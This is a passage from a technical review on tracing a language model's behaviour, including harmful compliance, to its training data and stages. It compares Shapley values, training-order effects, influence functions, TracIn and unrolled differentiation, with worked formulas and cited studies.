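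The amount of computation became a central problem when researchers applied the method to individual training examples. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *Data Shapley*, treated sources of data, which could be single examples, as the players and the trained model's performance as v(S). They rejected the leave-one-out effect because it violates their conditions for a fair valuation, and showed that those conditions lead to the Shapley value. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) describes how quickly the method spread, especially in healthcare. But 100 examples have more than 10³⁰ subsets, and most early methods had to retrain a model for every subset they sampled. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, instead calculate scores during the original run, with almost no extra computation in the fastest version, and have applied this to pretraining.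 Their scores measure the data's value to the specific model that run produced, whereas the earlier methods measure its value to the training procedure in general.

### Adding changes in log-probability

For preference data, arithmetic can replace most of the training runs. *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues, 2025) studies DPO and related methods, applied to one dataset at a time, with the model from each step used as the frozen baseline for the next. If every step reaches a unique, exact optimum, each dataset changes the relative log-probability of two responses by a fixed amount, whatever the model trained on before.

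The developer therefore needs only the original model π₀ and one model πᵢ for each dataset. For any set S, the score of response y to prompt x is

log π₀(y|x) + Σ [log πᵢ(y|x) − log π₀(y|x)],

where the sum runs over the datasets in S. This equals the log-probability that a model trained on all of S would assign to the response, apart from a constant that is the same for all responses to the prompt. Suppose the original model is equally likely to refuse a request or to comply with it. If training on one dataset makes refusal four times as likely as compliance, and training on another makes it three times as likely, the predicted ratio after both is twelve to one.

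Tamine and colleagues tested this on nine groups of preference data with four families of small models. They compared the calculated scores with the scores of models actually trained on three, six or nine of the groups. The average error was at most twice the difference between two runs of the same recipe with different seeds. They then computed Shapley values for all nine groups from nine trained models instead of 511, using three reward models to measure response quality. Most groups had broadly similar values under all three.

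The saving is impressive, but the method can't measure how often a model complies when it writes its own answers. It only scores existing responses, so Tamine and colleagues had each simulated model choose from a fixed list. More importantly, the formula assumes that datasets don't interact in their effect on log-probabilities. They can still interact in their effect on which response is chosen, because two changes that are each too small to alter the choice may alter it together. But if neither of two datasets alone makes a harmful answer more likely, the formula predicts that both together won't either. It would therefore miss data that are dangerous only in combination, which is the case where an analyst most needs the full set of models.

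The formula also gives each set of datasets a single score, regardless of training order. This requires training to reach the exact optimum, which real training doesn't do. When Tamine and colleagues changed the order, the models' preferences between responses differed by up to twice as much as they did between random seeds.

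## Does the real order of training change what a model learns?

When Tamine and colleagues trained on the same preference datasets in a different order, they got different models. This is a training-order effect. It is separate from counting-order dependence, which comes only from an analyst's arithmetic, and either can occur without the other. The following table gives invented rates of harmful compliance for two cases:

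| | Neither | A only | B only | A, then B | B, then A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only counting order matters | 10% | 14% | 12% | 40% | 40% |
| Training order matters | 10% | 14% | 12% | 16% | 30% |

The top row is the earlier example, in which both training orders produce the same rate but A's share depends on the counting order. In the bottom row, training on A and then B gives a purely additive result, with 4 points for A and 2 for B in either counting order. Training on B first would have produced a model that complies almost twice as often.

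### Why gradient steps do not commute

A training step moves the parameters θ a short distance opposite to the gradient, which points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the loss on datasets A and B at the starting point, and let η be the step size. The matrices H_A and H_B contain the second derivatives of the losses on A and B, respectively.

A step on A leads to θ − ηg_A. The next step uses B's gradient at this new point, which is approximately g_B − ηH_B g_A. The two steps therefore end at

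θ_AB ≈ θ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_B g_A.

Starting with B gives the same expression, except that the last term is η²H_A g_B. Subtracting one from the other leaves

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B).

The expression in parentheses is called a Lie bracket. *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (Sweeney, 2026) multiplies the whole right-hand side by the gradient of a third loss to estimate which order is better for a given target.

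Suppose a model has a single parameter that starts at 0, and the losses on datasets A and B are ½(θ − 1)² and ½(θ + 1)². With a step size of 0.1, one step on A and then one on B move the parameter to 0.1 and then to −0.01. The opposite order ends at +0.01. The difference of −0.02 is exactly what the formula gives, and it is small compared with a single step. But if the developer trains on each dataset until its loss stops falling, the parameter ends at −1 when B comes last and +1 when A comes last. *Commute Your Domains* (2025) works through the same kind of example with many parameters.

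If B is an exact copy of A, the two terms in the bracket cancel and training order doesn't matter, although counting order still can.

Sweeney tested how long the formula remains useful by training small parts of language models on two sources in both orders. After one step on each source, the sign of the estimate identified the better order in 98.1% of SFT comparisons and 98.9% of DPO comparisons. After 20 steps, accuracy fell to 73.1% and 72.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. Training stages often run for thousands of steps, so although the formula explains why order matters, it is a poor way to estimate the size of the effect over a whole stage.

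The best-known training-order effect is catastrophic forgetting, which McCloskey and Cohen described in 1989. A network loses an earlier ability while learning a new one. In *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, Kwapong (2026) trained small image classifiers on pairs of tasks in both orders. The amount a network forgot about task A almost exactly matched the difference in its loss on A between the two orders, with rank correlations of 0.96 to 1.00. Kwapong points out that this is nearly true by construction, because a network that trains on A last ends close to its best performance on A.

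Early data can also have a lasting effect. A 2019 study of critical learning periods found that image classifiers first trained on blurred pictures did not fully recover after later training on sharp ones.

### The same fine-tuning in different orders

*Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) compared pairs of fine-tuning tasks and found that models forgot more of a safety task when it came before a capability task than they forgot of a capability task when it came before a safety task. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, extended this to three harmless tasks in all six orders. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on writing code, summarizing German news and answering science questions, and measured compliance with 240 harmful requests after every stage. The Llama model complied with 5.8% at the start. The changes below, in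 percentage points, follow from their results:

| Training order | Code | Summaries | Science | Final rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, science | +24.6 | 0.0 | +12.9 | 43.3% |
| Code, science, summaries | +24.6 | −0.8 | +4.2 | 33.8% |
| Summaries, code, science | +1.7 | +22.9 | +21.7 | 52.1% |
| Summaries, science, code | −14.2 | +22.9 | +10.1 | 24.6% |
| Science, summaries, code | −2.5 | +11.7 | +4.6 | 19.6% |
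| Science, code, summaries | +11.7 | +5.8 | +4.6 | 27.9% |

The same code data raised harmful compliance by 24.6 points when it came first in one training sequence and lowered it by 14.2 points when it came last in another. In Mistral, code raised compliance by 7.1 points when it came first and lowered it by 15.0 or 8.7 points when it came last. The test counts harmful answers, so a lower rate doesn't necessarily mean the model refused more often. A model that has just trained on code may give worse answers to these requests.

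Code adds just under 8 points on average over the six rows. The six sequences produced six different models, so this average only resembles a Shapley value, which divides the change in one final model.

Most of these figures come from single runs. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated one order with three seeds, the final rates had a standard deviation of 1.3 points for Mistral and 2.5 for Llama, so chance could explain the smallest changes in the table but not the 32.5-point gap between the safest and least safe orders.

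They also tried mixing 500 safety examples into each stage while penalizing departures from the original model's outputs. Final compliance then varied only from 6.2% to 8.8% in Mistral and from 0.8% to 2.1% in Llama. The order effect nearly disappears in percentage points, though rates this close to zero have little room to differ. Llama's range corresponds to between two and five harmful answers. The safety examples also made Mistral refuse more harmless but sensitive requests, 61.5% of a test set compared with 13.0% before.

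The safer order can depend on the training method. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the same four datasets in two orders. With randomly selected examples, harmful requests succeeded 7.8% of the time in the first order and 15.5% in the second. With a method that protects parameters important to earlier tasks, they succeeded 15.5% of the time in the first order and 12.8% in the second, although a reversal of that size could be due to chance.

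Order also matters when the stages have different objectives. *SRFT* (2025) reports that SFT followed by RL gave better reasoning than RL followed by SFT on every benchmark. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (Acikgoz, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies distillation, in which a model writes answers and learns from a stronger model's probabilities for each token. A brief round of SFT beforehand raised accuracy after distillation from 33.6% to 35.4%. A model that had already gone through RL fell from 38.5% to 28.4% during distillation, even though its token probabilities moved closer to the stronger model's. When RL came second, distillation prepared models for it better than SFT did.

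### Order effects that appear later

A test taken immediately after training can miss an effect of training order. Lu and colleagues, who found that six copies of a partly pretrained model reacted differently to the same DPO, also trained two copies on the same filtered web text and safety text in opposite orders. Both copies then received identical SFT and DPO. Averaged over three tests, DPO reduced refusal of harmful requests by 20.9 points when the safety text had come last and by 35.9 points when it had come first.

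Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, found a similar advantage for recent data. They fine-tuned models on four datasets in sequence, placing the safety dataset first, second, third or last. They then applied the same unlearning procedures to each model, training against the safety data to try to erase it. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one procedure reduced the average log-probability of a refusal by 14.9 when the safety data had come first and by 2.9 when it had come last. Safety data was hardest to unlearn when it came last in 13 of 15 combinations of model and unlearning method.

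Yu and colleagues also prove, for a simplified linear model, that enough unlearning of this kind makes two models with different training orders diverge. The procedure therefore can't make both match a single model retrained without the data.

### Synthetic Persona Pretraining

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* that whether safety data should come last depends on the behavior. They used another model to write first-person reflections on about 10% of the documents in a pretraining corpus. The reflections average 53 tokens and respond to the preceding text in line with a constitution, a written statement of the values an assistant should hold.

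They pretrained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. One model saw the reflections from the start of pretraining, one only in midtraining, one in both periods, and one not at all. A fifth model learned nothing from the harmful documents and saw no reflections. All five then went through the same SFT on 300,000 conversations. Minder and colleagues compared them on three kinds of behavior:

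- **Constitution following:** On the harder part of a multiple-choice test, the model that saw reflections from the start scored about 14 points higher than the model that saw them only in midtraining.
- **Moral dilemmas:** The same model chose a risky or misaligned action about 19 points less often. Midtraining alone gave no improvement over having no reflections.
- **Jailbreak robustness:** All three models with reflections resisted jailbreaks better than the two without. Models that saw them in midtraining resisted best, whether or not they had also seen them earlier.

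The comparison is unusually well controlled because the early and midtraining recipes use exactly the same tokens. But "from the start" here means throughout pretraining, so the experiment compares spreading the reflections out with concentrating them near the end. It can't show that the earliest ones had a special effect. The advantage on moral dilemmas was also only about 4 points in smaller models trained on 100 billion tokens. Minder and colleagues measured this advantage by comparing the probabilities a model assigned to each option, so it may not carry over to what the model would write or do.

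The early reflections helped on moral dilemmas only when the SFT answers expressed the same values in the same first-person style. When Minder and colleagues used the original answers to the same prompts, the reflections brought no comparable benefit. The improvement therefore depends partly on an interaction between data at opposite ends of training, and not only on the timing of the reflections.

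### Influence that changes during training

Pretraining a new model for every possible position in the training order takes a lot of compute. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) instead estimate how an example's influence, the effect of giving it slightly more weight, changes during one training run. At each checkpoint, they sample many nearby versions of the model and check whether the losses on two examples rise and fall together. If they do, extra weight on one example should help the model with the other.

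Their theory predicts that influence can peak when a model moves from one way of solving a task, U, to another, V. Let π be the probability of U, and let dᵢ and dⱼ be the differences in the average losses on examples i and j between U and V. The transition adds

π(1 − π)dᵢdⱼ

to the covariance of the two losses. The factor π(1 − π) is 0.25 halfway through the transition but only 0.09 when one solution has a probability of 90%. The effect is therefore largest in the middle of a transition and for examples on which the two solutions differ most. Influence can also change sign, because two examples may help each other under U and interfere under V.

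Lee and colleagues first tested this on a small network that learns the features of animals and plants. The network learns to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and later individual species. Giving "dog" extra weight in training initially helps the network learn about "sparrow", since both are animals. It becomes harmful once the network has to separate mammals from birds, and the harm peaks when that distinction forms.

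Retraining without "dog" gave a similar curve. When Lee and colleagues removed examples only for short periods, the effect was greatest around the predicted peak. This is good evidence that the estimates capture a real effect in this network.

They then examined Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout pretraining. Influence among tokens that repeat an earlier pattern in the text began to grow around step 128, peaked around step 30,000 and then declined. Very early in training, learning opening brackets and similar marks helped the model learn closing ones, and vice versa, but the two soon began to interfere. In a separate small language model, giving repeated patterns more weight sped up learning more when it was done just as the model began to develop the ability to continue them than when it was done earlier.

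These results concern grammar and repetition, and no one has yet tested whether the influence of safety data changes in the same way. But they do show a problem with adding up an example's influence over a whole run. If "dog" helps with "sparrow" early and harms it later, the two effects can cancel and make an important example look irrelevant. The total may still be right for the final model, but it doesn't show when the example mattered. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2025) estimates the effect of removing an example at a particular point in a run, and finds that data from early and late in training have the most impact on the final model.

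### Attribution to a dataset at a given time

A dataset's effect depends on its position in training. The notation v(S) omits this position because S is a set, and sets have no order. We could use it in earlier sections only because we kept the components in their usual order. If the order can vary, three components give 16 possible recipes instead of 8, and ten give almost 9.9 million instead of 1,024.

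Developers rarely need to test every possible order. If a pipeline always runs SFT, then DPO, then RL, they can keep that order and vary only which stages are included. The share of behavioral change attributed to a dataset then applies to that dataset at its position in training, after certain data and before others. For example, code training lowered Llama's harmful compliance by 14.2 points when it followed training on summaries and science questions. This doesn't mean that code data make models safer in general, or that the effect would be the same if the code came first.

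When developers shuffle datasets together, the model trains on them over the same period, so it is natural to estimate a dataset's effect as an average over random shuffles. That average applies only to the stage in which the mixture appears. A developer who moves safety examples from SFT to midtraining has changed the component and needs a new estimate, even if the examples are the same.

Some conclusions hold in every order tested. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's main experiment, all six sequences left both models more likely to comply with harmful requests than at the start. One can therefore attribute the increase to the three datasets together, regardless of order, but each dataset's share of it depends on its position in the sequence.

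## What do influence functions and related methods measure?

A training mixture can contain millions of examples, too many for a developer to retrain the model without each one in turn. Training data attribution methods instead use gradients to estimate each example's effect, and can score a whole dataset after a single training run. But they don't all estimate the same quantity, and most of their scores don't add up to the change between two checkpoints.

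### Deriving the influence function

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s to study how one observation affects an estimate. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied them to modern machine learning.

Let R be the average loss over n training examples, and suppose that training has found the parameters θ̂ that minimize it. Now give one example, z, a small extra weight ε. At the new minimum, the gradient of the reweighted loss is zero:

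∇R(θ) + ε∇L(z, θ) = 0,

where L(z, θ) is the loss on z. Because ∇R is zero at θ̂, it is approximately H(θ − θ̂) nearby, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of R, also called the curvature. Solving for the change in the parameters gives

θ − θ̂ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).

Removing z altogether corresponds to ε = −1/n. If f is the behavior measure, the removal changes it by approximately

(1/n) ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

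The gradient on the right gives the direction in which the parameters would move without z. The inverse curvature accounts for how the other examples limit this movement, so the parameters move further in directions where the average loss is flat. The gradient on the left converts the movement into a change in behavior.

For example, if a model has one parameter θ and a loss of ½(θ − x)² on each data point x, the best θ is the average of the data. With five 0s and five 1s, θ̂ is 0.5 and H is 1. The formula predicts that removing one of the 1s will lower θ̂ by 0.05. The average of the remaining nine points is 0.444, so the actual fall is 0.056.

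The formula requires a behavior measure with a gradient. A compliance rate based on a judge's yes-or-no verdicts doesn't have a usable one, so analysts usually substitute the log-probability of a fixed response. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) subtracts a training example's influence on an incorrect sentence from its influence on a correct one. An analyst could compare a compliant response with a refusal in the same way. The scores would then measure influence on the relative probability of those two responses, not on how often the model complies when it writes its own.

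### A small reweighting near the final model

Koh and Liang's derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. Neural networks generally satisfy neither condition. To make the Hessian H invertible, analysts add a small constant to its diagonal. This is called damping, and it has the same effect as penalizing movement away from the current parameters.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, identified five reasons why influence scores differ from the results of retraining without an example:

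- **Warm start:** the influence function starts from the finished model, while retraining starts from scratch.
- **Damping:** the penalty keeps the new parameters close to the old ones.
- **Incomplete training:** training usually stops before it reaches a minimum, so part of the change on retraining comes from training for longer.
- **Linearization:** the formula treats the response to the new weight as a straight line.
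- **Approximate curvature:** H is too large to invert exactly.

Warm starts, damping and incomplete training accounted for most of the discrepancy in experiments that included language modeling. Errors from linearization and approximate curvature were at least ten times smaller for most networks. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions instead give fairly accurate estimates of what would happen if one removed an example from the finished model's training objective while keeping the parameters, and the predictions on other data, close to what they were.

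This can be very different from the effect of never having trained on the example. An example can be the only cause of a behavior and still have zero influence on the finished model. Suppose z is the only example that affects a parameter θ, its loss is ½(θ − 1)², and training moves θ from 0 to 1. The gradient of z's loss is then zero, so its influence is zero too. If the developer dropped z and continued training, θ would stay at 1. But if the developer retrained the model from scratch without z, θ would stay at 0.

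The difference matters even more when training has several stages. After RL, the parameters no longer minimize the SFT loss, and an influence score computed at those parameters describes the effect of slightly reweighting an SFT example near the final model, not how DPO and RL would have gone if SFT had used different data.

### TracIn follows the actual run

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents TracIn, which measures how much the behavior changed each time the model trained on an example, instead of considering a model trained without that example.

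Suppose that training uses one example at a time. At step t, the model trains on example zₜ, and its parameters change by −ηₜ∇L(zₜ, θₜ), where ηₜ is the step size. For a small step, the behavior measure changes by approximately

f(θₜ₊₁) − f(θₜ) ≈ −ηₜ ∇f(θₜ) · ∇L(zₜ, θₜ).

An example's TracIn score is the sum of these products over all the steps that used it. (Pruthi and colleagues use the loss on a test example as f and reverse the sign, so that a positive score means the example helped.) If we add the scores of all the examples, the left-hand sides cancel except at the ends, leaving

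f(θ_T) − f(θ₀),

the total change over the T steps of training. This is the stage-by-stage sum from the first section with every step as its own stage. TracIn is therefore a sequential decomposition along one path, the path that training actually took. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, compares it to Integrated Gradients, a method that divides a prediction among input features by following a path between two inputs.

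TracIn has the same limitation as the stage-by-stage sum. If an SFT example changes how the model responds to later training, TracIn attributes the resulting effect to the later examples.

Real training uses batches of examples, and Pruthi and colleagues note that there is no obvious way to divide the exact effect of a batch among its examples. The approximation avoids this problem because gradients add, so each example's share is the product of its own gradient with ∇f. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, the predicted change at each step had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change. Small errors can still accumulate over thousands of steps, but an analyst can check the accumulated error by comparing the sum of the predicted changes with the known total change.

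Replaying every step is usually impractical, so the common version of TracIn computes gradients only at a few saved checkpoints, as if the model had trained on every example at each of them. This makes the sum less exact. It also mostly removes the dependence on training order, which Pruthi and colleagues consider an improvement because another run would use a different order.

"Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent" also argues that TracIn suits repetitive data better than leave-one-out effects do, because it credits each copy of an example with the change that occurred when the model trained on it. In a test on image data with some deliberately wrong labels, the top fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the errors, compared with less than half for influence functions. That makes TracIn useful for cleaning data, but the test doesn't show that its scores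 predict the effect of removing an example.

### EK-FAC, TRAK and unrolled differentiation

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its curvature matrix has a trillion entries. EK-FAC approximates this matrix by combining two matrices of a million entries each, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. It then corrects the scale using another pass through the data. TRAK compresses each example's gradient with a random projection and estimates the curvature from the compressed gradients. Both methods make influence scores practical to compute for large models, but they still estimate effects near a final model.

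Unrolled differentiation estimates how skipping an example at a particular step would have changed the end of the run. If the model skips z at step s, its parameters immediately differ by η_s∇L(z, θ_s). Each later step k multiplies this difference by approximately I − ηₖHₖ, where I is the identity matrix and Hₖ is the curvature for that step's batch. The effect on the final model is therefore about

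η_s ∇f(θ_T)ᵀ [(I − η_T₋₁H_T₋₁) ⋯ (I − η_s₊₁H_s₊₁)] ∇L(z, θ_s).

With a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, each later step shrinks the difference by 10%, so about 12% remains after 20 steps. TracIn does not multiply by these shrinkage factors because it measures the effect at step s, whether or not it lasted.

*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* introduces Data Value Embedding, a method that does unrolling with less computation. It works backward from the last step to compute everything in the formula except ∇f, and stores the result for each example as a compressed vector. Scoring an example against a new behavior then takes a single dot product. On a model with 410 million parameters, the method processed training examples 16 times as fast as LoGra, an efficient way to compute influence functions.

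Unlike influence functions, Data Value Embedding can give two identical examples different scores if they appear at different points in training. An early text on quantum computing, for example, loses influence if the model later trains on many similar texts. The estimator by Zhang and colleagues extends unrolling to whole training stages.

The example of the two firms from the first section shows how much the choice of method matters. Their datasets together cause a harmful compliance rate of 20%, but neither causes any harmful compliance alone. Suppose the compliance rate is 20xy percent, where x and y both rise from 0 to 1 over the whole run. Each of firm A's examples raises x by the same small amount, and each of firm B's does the same for y.

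| Method | Firm A | Firm B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, all of A before B | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| TracIn, A and B shuffled | about 10 | about 10 | 20 |
| Unrolled differentiation | 20 | 20 | 40 |

When the data are shuffled, x and y rise together and TracIn gives each firm about 10 points, which is also its Shapley value here. Unrolled differentiation correctly estimates that removing either firm's data would eliminate all 20 points. Adding its two estimates counts the interaction twice, as adding leave-one-out effects does.

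### Accuracy in language models

Most unrolling methods assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, which carries momentum from earlier steps and rescales each parameter's update. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu et al., 2026) derives a version for AdamW and compares its estimates with the measured effects of skipping individual examples and repeating the rest of the run. For GPT-2, accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation with the measured effects from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84, depending on the learning rate. For Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest learning rate but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest.

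The remaining error grows with the learning rate and with the number of steps after the example. Estimates should therefore be best for data near the end of a short fine-tuning run with a low learning rate, and worst for data from early in a long run. This limits their use for tracing a final model's behavior to pretraining.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether high-scoring examples contain what the model needed to learn. They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. For test questions that only the model trained on the full data answered correctly, they measured what share of the ten highest-scoring training sentences came from the removed set. The share was up to 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", but at most 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself" and 35% for facts.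 A keyword search scored 100% on reflexive pronouns.

A low score in this test isn't always a mistake, because a model can learn from indirect evidence. "The boy hurt his knee" doesn't contain a reflexive pronoun but may help a model learn when to use "himself". Sindlinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Dai and colleagues in which removing high-scoring indirect sentences reduced accuracy more than removing random ones. But when the method that did best on grammar was applied to facts, two-thirds of its top sentences mentioned only one of the two relevant names, such as Paris without France. K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC, was the most consistent method overall, though each model was trained only once.

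Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents had taught it each fact. In one task, the model learned that a made-up function always returned a certain value. When a single document taught each fact, TRAK ranked that document first about 90% of the time and EK-FAC 70%. With 50 documents per fact, less than 10% of TRAK's top 50 were correct, compared with 45% of EK-FAC's. TracIn and SOURCE, a form of unrolling, did poorly throughout. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the test question reduced TRAK's score to nearly zero.

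Part of the problem was the usual training loss. Its gradient for a token contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. A token the model predicts confidently therefore has almost no gradient, like the example above whose loss had fallen to zero. Yu, Wang and colleagues instead used log-odds, which removes this factor, and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one case with 50 documents per fact, this raised the proportion found by a simple gradient product from 1% to 100%.

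This is a large improvement at finding the source of a fact, but that is different from estimating the effect of removing a document. If 50 documents teach the same fact, removing one may change very little, so a low influence score for it could be correct. Safety datasets with thousands of similar refusals probably have the same problem.

### Comparison with the economists' methods

Influence scores can't serve as shares of the total change, because they sum to zero when the model is at a minimum of the training loss, where the gradients of all the training examples sum to zero. In the example with ten data points, removing a 1 lowers the average by an estimated 0.05, and removing a 0 raises it by the same amount. The ten scores sum to zero wherever training started, and so however much training changed the model.

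The table below compares the methods for k components. Economists' methods have no equivalent of training order unless they are applied to training runs, where v(S) is defined for a fixed order.

| Method | Reference | Interactions | Sum to total? | Sensitive to training order? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential count | Components already counted | Go to the component counted later | Yes | Order kept fixed | Up to k runs |
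| Leave-one-out | Full recipe | Counted for every component involved | No | Order kept fixed | k extra runs |
| Oaxaca-Blinder | One group, or a pooled one | Go to the explained or unexplained part | Yes | Not applicable | Two regressions |
| Gelbach's formula | Full regression | Assumes none | Yes | Not applicable | Two regressions |
| Shapley value | Every combination | Split equally | Yes | Order kept fixed | 2ᵏ − 1 runs |
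| Biewen's interaction terms | Starting model | Reported separately | Yes, with the interactions | Order kept fixed | 2ᵏ − 1 runs |
| Influence functions, including EK-FAC | Final model | Ignored | No | No | A gradient per example, plus curvature |
| TRAK | One or more final models | Ignored | No | No | Compressed gradients for each model |
| TracIn | Model before each step | Credited when they appear | Approximately | Yes, but much less with few checkpoints | Gradients at each step or checkpoint |
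| Unrolled differentiation, including Data Value Embedding | Actual run | Ignored when adding scores | No | Yes | Gradients and curvature throughout the run |

TracIn is the only gradient method in the table that divides up the total change, and it counts contributions in a single order. The other methods' scores are closer to leave-one-out effects, so converting them into percentages that add up to 100 does not decompose the change.

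### Adding scores over a group of examples

Questions about a dataset concern many examples at once, and the usual practice is to add up their scores. With a first-order score I, the estimated effect of removing A and B together is always I(A) + I(B). The estimated interaction is therefore

[I(A) + I(B)] − I(A) − I(B) = 0,

whatever the data. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, point out that this additivity comes from the approximation and is not a property of retraining.

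In the ten-point example, removing all five 1s lowers the average from 0.5 to 0. Adding up their influence scores predicts a fall of only 0.25. Adding up the exact effects of removing each one alone predicts 0.28, so better scores for individual examples would barely help.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, derive the size of this error for linear regression. Removing all c copies of a data point has

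c(1 − h)/(1 − ch)

times the effect of removing one copy, where h, the point's leverage, measures how strongly it determines the model's own prediction for it. In our example h is 0.1, so removing five copies has nine times the effect of removing one. Points can also cancel out, so that removing two of them has less effect than removing one. Hu and colleagues prove that picking the examples with the largest individual effects can miss the most influential group, even if those effects are exact.

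The error can be large for safety data. For the two redundant safety datasets described earlier, adding the leave-one-out effects predicts a 4-point rise in harmful compliance from removing both, but the actual rise would be 32 points.

Summed scores can still rank groups roughly correctly by their effect. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, removed groups of up to a quarter of the training data from five datasets and retrained logistic regression models. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was at least 0.89, although the predictions were usually too small. But these models are simple, and their loss has a single minimum. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, show that the term the first-order formula omits grows with the square of the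 group's share of the data. Including this term improved their estimates for linear models, but no method they tried worked well across different groups in deep networks.

Heo and colleagues add a term for each pair of examples, based on the curvature of the behavior measure. Their scores matched the results of retraining much better than ordinary influence functions did in six tests, the largest of which used a small image classifier. When they used the method to choose instruction data for Llama 3.1 8B, it gave the best results on five of seven tasks, while choosing by ordinary influence did worse than choosing at random. The method still assumes that the parameter changes from different examples add up. In the ten-point example, the behavior measure is the parameter itself, which has no curvature, so the correction is zero and the prediction stays at 0.25.

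### Every behavior has a highest-ranked example

Sun and colleagues, who measured how Olmo 3's values change, raise an objection that would apply even to accurate scores. After DPO, the model was more willing to validate the beliefs of a user with signs of psychosis. The researchers scored every preference pair by comparing the model's internal activity on the two responses. In the highest-scoring pair, the accepted response complied with a request that the rejected one refused, which seems to explain the change.

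But the same dataset also had a lowest-scoring pair, which favored refusal. Some example always scores highest, so an analyst can always find one that looks responsible. The ranking doesn't explain why the pairs that favored refusal didn't prevent the change. The test prompt might have resembled the compliant examples more closely, or DPO might have taught the model a general tendency to be helpful.

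TracIn partly addresses this objection because its scores approximately add up to the change. Suppose 6,000 compliant pairs each raise the log-probability of a harmful response by 0.001, and 4,000 other pairs each lower it by the same amount. The scores show that the net change of +2 came from the greater number of compliant pairs, and that the highest-ranked pair had little effect on its own. Real datasets may often be like this. Sun and colleagues could predict changes in values about equally well from 1% of a dataset, which suggests that the relevant signal was spread across many examples. But if the compliant pairs had outweighed the others because their gradients were larger, the sum would not explain why they were larger.

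Sun and colleagues recommend trying to predict behavioral changes from the data before training, because a prediction can turn out to be wrong. A ranking made after training will always place some data at the top, even if that data didn't cause the change. Their own predictions were better than chance, though a general shift in refusal may account for much of that success.

An influence ranking can also be wrong, and retraining can reveal the error. A developer can remove the highest-ranked examples, retrain, and compare the result with a control model trained without the same number of randomly chosen examples. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) treats retraining from scratch without the top examples as the true measure of their influence. If the behavior weakens much more than in the control, those examples contributed to it, regardless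 of how many others counteracted them. This test is necessary because several studies have found that influence estimates correspond only weakly to the effects of deleting or reweighting data in large language models, as *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes.

Retraining can also help explain why the opposing examples were outweighed. The developer could remove only the compliant pairs that closely resemble the psychosis prompt. If resemblance was the reason, the retrained model should be more careful with that prompt and change little elsewhere. If DPO instead taught a general tendency to comply, removing those few pairs should make little difference, and the developer would have to change a much larger part of the dataset.

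## Can the effect of a whole stage be estimated without retraining?

A developer who wants to know what DPO contributed to a finished model can return to the SFT checkpoint, skip DPO and repeat RL. Zhang and colleagues estimate the result without retraining, using the record of the original run. Unlike Data Value Embedding, their method scores whole stages and accounts for momentum and weight decay, which most real training uses.

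Let f be the behavior measure, in their experiments the log-probability of a given answer, and let θ_K be the parameters after all K steps of training. In this notation, the effect of a stage S is

f(θ_K) − f(θ_K without S).

A stage can be any set of updates, from a single step to all of pretraining. The counterfactual run omits the stage without substituting other data.

The effect of the last stage is the change between the last two checkpoints, but the effect of an earlier stage also includes any influence it had on later training.

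### From one update to a whole stage

With momentum, each update follows a velocity v, which combines the newest gradient g with a fraction μ of the previous velocity. Weight decay, with strength λ, pulls the parameters toward zero. One step of training is then

vₖ₊₁ = μvₖ + gₖ + λθₖ

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − ηvₖ₊₁,

where η is the learning rate. The estimator starts with a single update at step t and records how much it changed the parameters and the velocity:

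d = θₜ₊₁ − θₜ and u = vₜ₊₁ − vₜ.

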